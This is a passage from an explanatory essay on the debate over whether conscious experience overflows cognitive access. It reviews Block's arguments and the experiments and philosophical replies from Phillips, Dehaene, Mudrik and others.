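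Block also expected unconscious details to be in early visual areas, but Sligte and colleagues had found the lasting traces in V4, a later visual area. Naccache and Dehaene had suggested that letter identities are held in V4 until they receive attention, so this finding fits their account as well as his.

The philosopher Ian Phillips suggests that observers who report whether a rectangle has turned may be guessing from unconscious information, as people with blindsight do, since they have only two answers to choose from. Block replies by citing an experiment in which observers saw eight coloured drawings and, after detecting a change, had to pick the original drawing from four. When a cue appeared during the blank, they retained about four drawings in enough detail to do both tasks, compared with slightly more than one when the cue came late. Block thinks conscious memory is a more plausible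 explanation than unconscious information. He may be right, but the cue had already directed attention to the drawing before observers answered, and both sides agree that people can become conscious of an item they attend to. The result therefore doesn't show whether observers were conscious of the drawing before the cue.

### Can a late cue change the experience?

Phillips questions an assumption that both sides have so far shared, that by the time the cue comes, people have either experienced the letters or not. In *Perception and iconic memory*, he objects to the standard account of Sperling's experiment, on which people consciously perceive at least nine letters even though they remember only about four. He suggests that a cue can affect how people experience something that has already disappeared. If so, a high tone may help make them experience the top row in detail, and a low tone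 the bottom row. They would never have experienced all three rows in detail, and they would notice no change when the tone sounded, because there was no earlier, vaguer experience to compare.

Claire Sergent and colleagues (2013) found that later cues can affect perception in roughly this way. They showed people a single striped patch so faint that they often missed it, then drew attention to its location after it had gone. Even when the cue came 400 milliseconds later, people judged the patch's orientation better and more often said they had seen it. Since there was only one patch, the cue was not helping them choose among several items in memory. Sergent and colleagues concluded that the cue could make people conscious of a patch they would otherwise have missed.

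This fits the workspace theory well. If ignition comes about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, Sperling's immediate tone arrives before the workspace's contents are fixed. But the patches were at the threshold of visibility, whereas Sperling's letters were easy to see. Timing is a bigger problem for the experiments with rectangles, where the cue could come a second or more after the array had gone, well beyond the delays that Sergent tested. Phillips could say that experience can still change even that late, but he would then have to explain how people can act on what they see in the meantime. His suggestion is therefore a good reply to Sperling's experiment but a much weaker one to Landman's and Sligte's.

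### The colours of the other rows

Zohar Bronfman and colleagues (2014) sought evidence about unattended items without asking people to report them one by one. They flashed a grid of 24 coloured letters in four rows and told people beforehand which row to attend to. People recalled a letter from that row, then judged whether the colours in the other three rows had been similar or varied. People could judge the colours without getting worse at recalling letters. The researchers concluded that people had experienced the colours of the other letters without using working memory for them. Those rows contained 18 letters, so this would be a clear case of overflow.

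The conclusion requires that people cannot judge the variety of the colours without experiencing the individual colours. Emily Ward, Adam Bear and Brian Scholl (2016) tested this and found that people judged the variety accurately while describing their awareness of the individual colours as coarse or absent. Participants also failed to notice when all the unattended letters changed colour during a trial. Ward and colleagues concluded that people can be aware of a summary without being aware of the items it summarises. If so, the workspace would need to hold only one fact about the other rows.

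A later experiment also limits the claim that judging colour variety doesn't impair letter recall. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, found no impairment when the letters were near the centre of vision, as in the original study. They then arranged the 24 letters in a large circle, about 21 degrees from where people were looking. People judged colour variety correctly 74.4 per cent of the time in the cued quarter of the circle and 66.3 per cent in the rest. They also recalled slightly fewer letters when they had to judge the uncued part, 47.0 per cent compared with 50.5.

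Hawkins and colleagues also asked people to rate how clearly they had seen the colours on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 meant a vague sense that the letters were coloured, without a clear perception of individual colours. The average rating was 1.99 for the uncued letters and only slightly higher, at 2.18, for the cued ones.

Block can explain the unnoticed colour changes as he explains change blindness, by saying that people experienced both colours but did not compare them. The descriptions are harder for him to dismiss, because he accepts people's reports that they saw all the letters. He could say that the colours had faded from memory by the time people described them, since in Hawkins's experiment almost a second passed before the first question, and the question about clarity came last.

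## Can experience be separated from access when reports are the evidence?

In every experiment so far, people have answered questions about what they saw, which they cannot do without accessing something. Block calls this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. To find out which brain activity makes up experience, scientists begin with clear cases, in which people are sure what they are experiencing and nobody has reason to doubt them. But in these cases people also have access to what they experience, so the activity scientists find may belong to the experience, the access or both.

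### The faces that G.K. denied seeing

Block illustrates the puzzle with a patient known as G.K., whose brain injury causes visuo-spatial extinction. G.K. can identify a single object on either side, but when there is an object on each side, the one on the right draws his attention away from the left. He then identifies only the object on the right and says he does not see the other. The neuroscientist Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned G.K.'s brain while he looked at such displays, and measured activity in the fusiform face area, a region that becomes active when people see or imagine faces. When G.K. denied seeing a face on the left, this area was almost as active as when he reported seeing one.

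G.K. may have experienced the face without knowing it, or experiencing a face may require more than activity in the brain's face area. Nobody thinks that a face area kept alive in a bottle would have experiences, so Block distinguishes the core neural basis of an experience, which determines what the experience is of, such as a face rather than a house, from the total neural basis, which is enough to produce the experience. G.K. may have had the core neural basis without the rest of the total. He would deny seeing the face in either case, so we cannot use his denial to decide between the two explanations.

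One response, which Block calls metaphysical correlationism, is that G.K. had no experience of the face because the machinery of access is part of what makes up an experience. Another, epistemic correlationism, is that G.K. may have had the experience but science could never establish it. Block attributes this second view to Dehaene and Changeux, and Kouider and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the separation of experience from access was "possibly immune to scientific investigation". Block rejects both views but argues mainly against epistemic correlationism. He thinks the question also matters in practice. If patients in a vegetative state can have rich experiences without access to them, a family might reasonably consider this when deciding whether to remove a feeding tube.

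### The mesh argument

Block proposes to escape the puzzle by inference to the best explanation, which means choosing the theory that makes the most sense of all the evidence, from reports and brain recordings alike. He compares the problem to errors of measurement. Astronomers have only measurements to tell them how wrong their measurements of the Moon's diameter are, but they can model the sources of error and test the models' predictions. His 2007 "mesh" argument applies this method by fitting psychology and neuroscience together:

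1. Experience has a larger capacity than the workspace, so there must be some mechanism outside the workspace that accounts for the difference.
2. Coalitions of neurons at the back of the brain compete with one another, and the winners trigger activity at the front, which puts their contents into the workspace.
3. A losing coalition can be almost as strong as a winning one.
4. If strong losing coalitions are enough for experience, people can experience many items while accessing only a few. If experience also requires workspace activity, this explanation is not available.
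5. So we have reason to think that the machinery of access is no part of experience.

Block's evidence for the competition comes partly from workspace theorists. Claire Sergent and Dehaene asked people to rate the visibility of a number word that appeared shortly after another target in a rapid series. The scale was continuous, but people mostly chose one end or the other, as if the word had either won the competition or lost it. Kouider and colleagues distracted people from a word that was clear enough to identify. The word strongly activated visual areas without triggering the frontal coalitions, whereas a masked word had little effect even on the visual areas.

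Block adds that a losing coalition must be recurrent, meaning that earlier and later visual areas send signals back and forth. A magnetic pulse to V5, an area that responds to motion, can make people see moving flashes of light. If a pulse to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, follows about 50 milliseconds later, the flashes look mostly stationary. This suggests that the experience of motion depends on signals returning to V1. But people had to report the flashes, so the result does not show that recurrent activity without access is enough for experience.

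Block's mesh argument has little force for anyone who rejects overflow. Workspace theorists accept steps 2 and 3, and they call the losing coalitions preconscious. On their account, the back of the brain holds many details unconsciously and a few of them reach the workspace, which explains the partial-report results as well as overflow does. Victor Lamme, who largely agrees with Block about which states are conscious, noted that their opponents could offer their own mesh argument. Block replied that such an argument would not explain overflow, but this is a defect only if overflow occurs. Block's argument therefore shows how overflow could work in the brain but gives no independent reason to believe in it.

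Block is right that we cannot call losing coalitions unconscious merely because people cannot report them, since that assumes metaphysical correlationism. His theory predicts recurrent activity for the unaccessed items in Sperling's and Landman's experiments, but finding it would not settle the dispute, because a workspace theorist could hold that unconscious representations are recurrent too.

The philosopher Tyler Burge thought that Block could reach his conclusion without the neuroscience. A sensation of red happens at a particular time, and Burge saw no reason to count a person's readiness to report it later as part of it. This is a good objection to tying experience to potential access, but it is weaker against the workspace theory, on which experience consists in broadcasting, because broadcasting also happens at a particular time.

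### Which reports should we believe?

Block believes people who say they saw all the letters, but he allows that G.K. may be wrong when he says he saw no face. Naccache and Dehaene think this is inconsistent. If Block defines experience as something other than what people can report, they argue, he should not use their reports as evidence that it exists. And if reports are his only evidence, they see no reason to accept a major distinction between experience and reportability.

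Block answers that defining something does not restrict the evidence that can be used to identify it. Chemists define an acid as a substance that donates protons, but they may use any sort of evidence to identify one. He thinks researchers studying consciousness have to start with reports but can later overrule some of them. People with Anton's syndrome, for example, are blind but say they can see. Naccache and Dehaene also overrule reports when they say that readers are mistaken in thinking they see a normal page of text.

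Several other commentators worried that Block's position would leave no way to rule out experience anywhere. If G.K.'s denial is not decisive, the retina might also have experiences that nobody can report. Block calls this worry "panpsychic disaster" and answers that the best explanation can still exclude such cases. When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people experience the face and the house in alternation, while activity in the retina stays the same. Retinal activity therefore cannot explain the difference between the two experiences.

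This reasoning works for the retina because its activity stays constant while people's reports change. It is harder to use it to separate experience from access, because the two change together in all the clear cases. Block points out that we can learn about water that nobody will ever observe, because our access to water isn't part of what water is. Experience may also be independent of our access to it, but we need a reason to think so, and the mesh argument gives one only to people who already accept overflow.

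### A colour area cut off from the brain

Cohen and Dennett developed this worry in 2011 with a thought experiment in which surgeons disconnect the brain's colour area from the systems for attention, memory and speech, but leave its input and internal activity intact. The patient looks at a red apple and says that he cannot see its colour. If local activity is enough for experience, he may still be experiencing red. Cohen and Dennett argue that no experiment could confirm or refute this, and that a theory that implies it is therefore not scientific.

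Block replies that overflow does not require inaccessible experience, since Sperling's observers could have accessed any of the letters. Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, also thinks Cohen and Dennett's argument misses the main dispute. At best, it counts against experiences with no function at all. Workspace theorists make the much stronger claim that the content of an experience must be directly available for a wide range of tasks, such as reasoning and report. An experience without this availability could still affect a person's emotions, or become available once the person attends to it.

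This is a good defence of the overflow argument, but the mesh argument brings the problem back. Block says that recurrent activity in G.K.'s face area would be evidence of an experience that G.K. cannot know about in the circumstances. The isolated colour area is a more extreme case. Block could deny that the surgical patient experiences red, arguing that the total neural basis may include connections to the thalamus and upper brainstem that the surgeons have cut. But he would then face the original puzzle of how to tell which connections experience requires and which serve only access.

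### Reinterpreting the evidence on both sides

At a conference in 2012, Block bet that scientists would settle within the decade whether experience requires cognitive access. Phillips found no consensus six years later, and there is still none in 2026. According to Phillips, critics can resist any experiment that seems to show experience without access by accepting what it shows about the information in the brain, then questioning the assumption that people experienced that information.

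He applies the recipe to an experiment in which Lamme's group asked people how confident they were of their answers. People remembered about ten rectangles when the cue came during the blank and just under six when it came late, but their confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well in both conditions. The researchers concluded that fragile memory is conscious. Phillips objects that people rated their confidence only about the rectangle the cue had picked out. The ratings do not show that they could have judged the other rectangles equally well before the cue.

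The recipe can also be used against evidence for the workspace theory. Sergent and colleagues concluded that a late cue can make people conscious of a faint patch they would otherwise have missed. Phillips replies that the cue may have preserved an experience that people would otherwise have forgotten before they could report it. He makes a similar point about the experiment in which people judged the variety of the colours but did not report seeing individual ones. Both sides agree that the individual colours never entered working memory, so both expect people not to report them.

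### A noise that people notice when it stops

In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) tried to produce a clear case of experience without access. They built a laboratory version of Block's drill, using a faint, steady noise that people might notice only when it stopped. In each of 48 trials, participants heard a mixture of sounds, such as barking dogs and a tone, and answered questions about what they could hear. Two thirds of the trials also included one of six similar versions of the faint noise. The experimenters turned off the other sounds until only the noise remained, and asked, "Do you hear something?" They then stopped the noise, asked whether anything had changed, played two noises, and asked which one participants had been hearing.

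Participants sometimes said they heard nothing and then noticed a change when the noise stopped. Of 103 people, 41 did so at least four times. Amir and colleagues analysed the choices of 40 of them, leaving out one woman who never both heard the noise and noticed it stop in the same trial. The percentages of correct choices below are converted from the odds in the statistical analysis, and guessing would give 50%.

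| What participants said | Share of noise trials, all 103 people | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| They heard the noise and noticed it stop | 67.7% | about 82% |
| They heard nothing but noticed a change | 12.3% | about 71% |
| They heard nothing and noticed no change | 20.0% | about 54%, not reliably above chance |

Amir and colleagues argue that participants who noticed only the change had experienced the noise all along without access to it. They reason that unconscious processing should have been the same whether or not people noticed the change, because the sound was the same. But people chose correctly more often when they noticed the change. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the comparison included only the 20 people with enough trials of each kind. Unconscious processing may also have varied between trials. If the brain sometimes registered the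 sound more strongly without any experience of it, that would have helped people both notice the change and choose correctly.

A second experiment tested whether people could work out what the noise had been like just from hearing it stop. Another 40 participants heard a tone and then only 30, 40 or 50 milliseconds of noise. Even when they said they had heard the noise, their choices were no better than chance at 30 and 40 milliseconds and only about 58% correct at 50. The ending alone therefore seems to carry too little information. But a brief noise may differ from the end of a long one that people have grown used to, and Amir and colleagues recommend further research on this.

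It is also doubtful that participants had no access while the noise was playing. They were somewhat less confident of their answers when they later noticed a change, averaging 3.88 on a five-point scale compared with 4.19 when they noticed nothing. In the first four trials with noise, they more often noticed only the change than reported the noise while it was playing. In later trials, the reverse was true. They may have learned what to listen for, or decided that a faint hiss counted as "something". If they had heard the hiss faintly from the start, they had faint access as well as faint experience, as some of Block's critics had said about the drill.

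### When "no" does not mean that people saw nothing

A study of inattentional blindness gives another reason to be careful with denials. In experiments on this effect, people concentrate on a demanding task, such as comparing the lengths of two lines, while something unexpected appears in plain view. Many later say they noticed nothing unusual, and researchers have often inferred that they did not see it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked the usual yes-or-no question, then made participants choose an answer about the object's location or colour. Those who had denied noticing anything still did better than chance.

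The experiments also included trials in which nothing unexpected appeared. By measuring how often people said "yes" on these trials, researchers could distinguish poor vision from reluctance to say "yes". People tended to say "no" when they were unsure. The results are consistent with people having seen the object but not reported it. But people with blindsight also answer better than chance about things they say they cannot see, so correct answers alone do not show experience.

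The finding helps Block because it makes a denial like G.K.'s weaker evidence that there was no experience. But it also weakens the case for experience without access in Amir's study, which relies on people's denials that they heard the noise. Someone who says "no" out of caution may still have had some access.

### Two kinds of consciousness or two conditions for it?

Researchers can also record brain activity while people look at things they do not have to report. The Cogitate Consortium, which brought together supporters of rival theories, published such a test in *Nature* in 2025. Activity in posterior visual areas lasted about as long as the picture stayed in view. Frontal cortex carried some information about what people saw and responded when a picture appeared. Workspace theorists had predicted that it would respond again when the picture disappeared, but it generally did not. The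 sustained posterior activity fits Block's view of experience, but it might also carry unconscious content that becomes conscious only with the frontal response.

In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) think that findings like these support both sides. They compare the dispute to one about colour vision, in which one theory was based on three kinds of receptor and the other on opposed pairs of colours. Each theory turned out to be right about a different stage of the process. They think Block was mistaken to treat experience and access as two types of consciousness, when they are two conditions that every conscious state must meet. The brain must organise information in a way that could give it a particular feel, and other systems must access that information.

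Liad Mudrik, who also worked on the noise experiment, now thinks that people in such cases process the noise unconsciously until they gain access to it, and that it can then become conscious in retrospect. Mudrik and colleagues say this removes the difficulty of distinguishing experience without access from unconscious processing, because their account classifies both as unconscious.

Their notion of access is broader than the one Block attacks. It requires only that information be integrated with other systems and can have some minimal influence on thought or behaviour. Reporting is a further step, which memory or language may limit. On this view, experience can overflow report but not access, and people who could not name most of Sperling's letters were not necessarily wrong to say they saw them all. The view allows experience to be as rich as Block thinks it may be, but drops his assumption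 that people have access to only about four items. A workspace theorist who accepted it would need a new account of how much the workspace can hold.

Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction* (2026), denies that Block was confused. Block's distinction is easy to restate as two conditions. The first is that there is something it is like to be in a state, and the second is that the state's content is cognitively available. Mudrik and colleagues agree that these concepts differ, which leaves open whether a state can meet one condition without the other. They also say that information with no possible influence on behaviour is unconscious. Block can accept this, because an experience may affect behaviour without being available for reasoning and report.

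Phillips adds that their distinction is not new. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel had already separated what makes an experience the particular experience it is from what makes it an experience at all, and Block's core and total neural bases mark a similar difference in the brain. Using Block's terms for this distinction would leave his original question without a name. Phillips calls the proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace", because it makes access necessary for consciousness by definition, which Block and Lamme deny. Even if we agreed to call the activity in G.K.'s face area unconscious because he had no access to it, we would still not know whether there was anything it was like for him when the face appeared.
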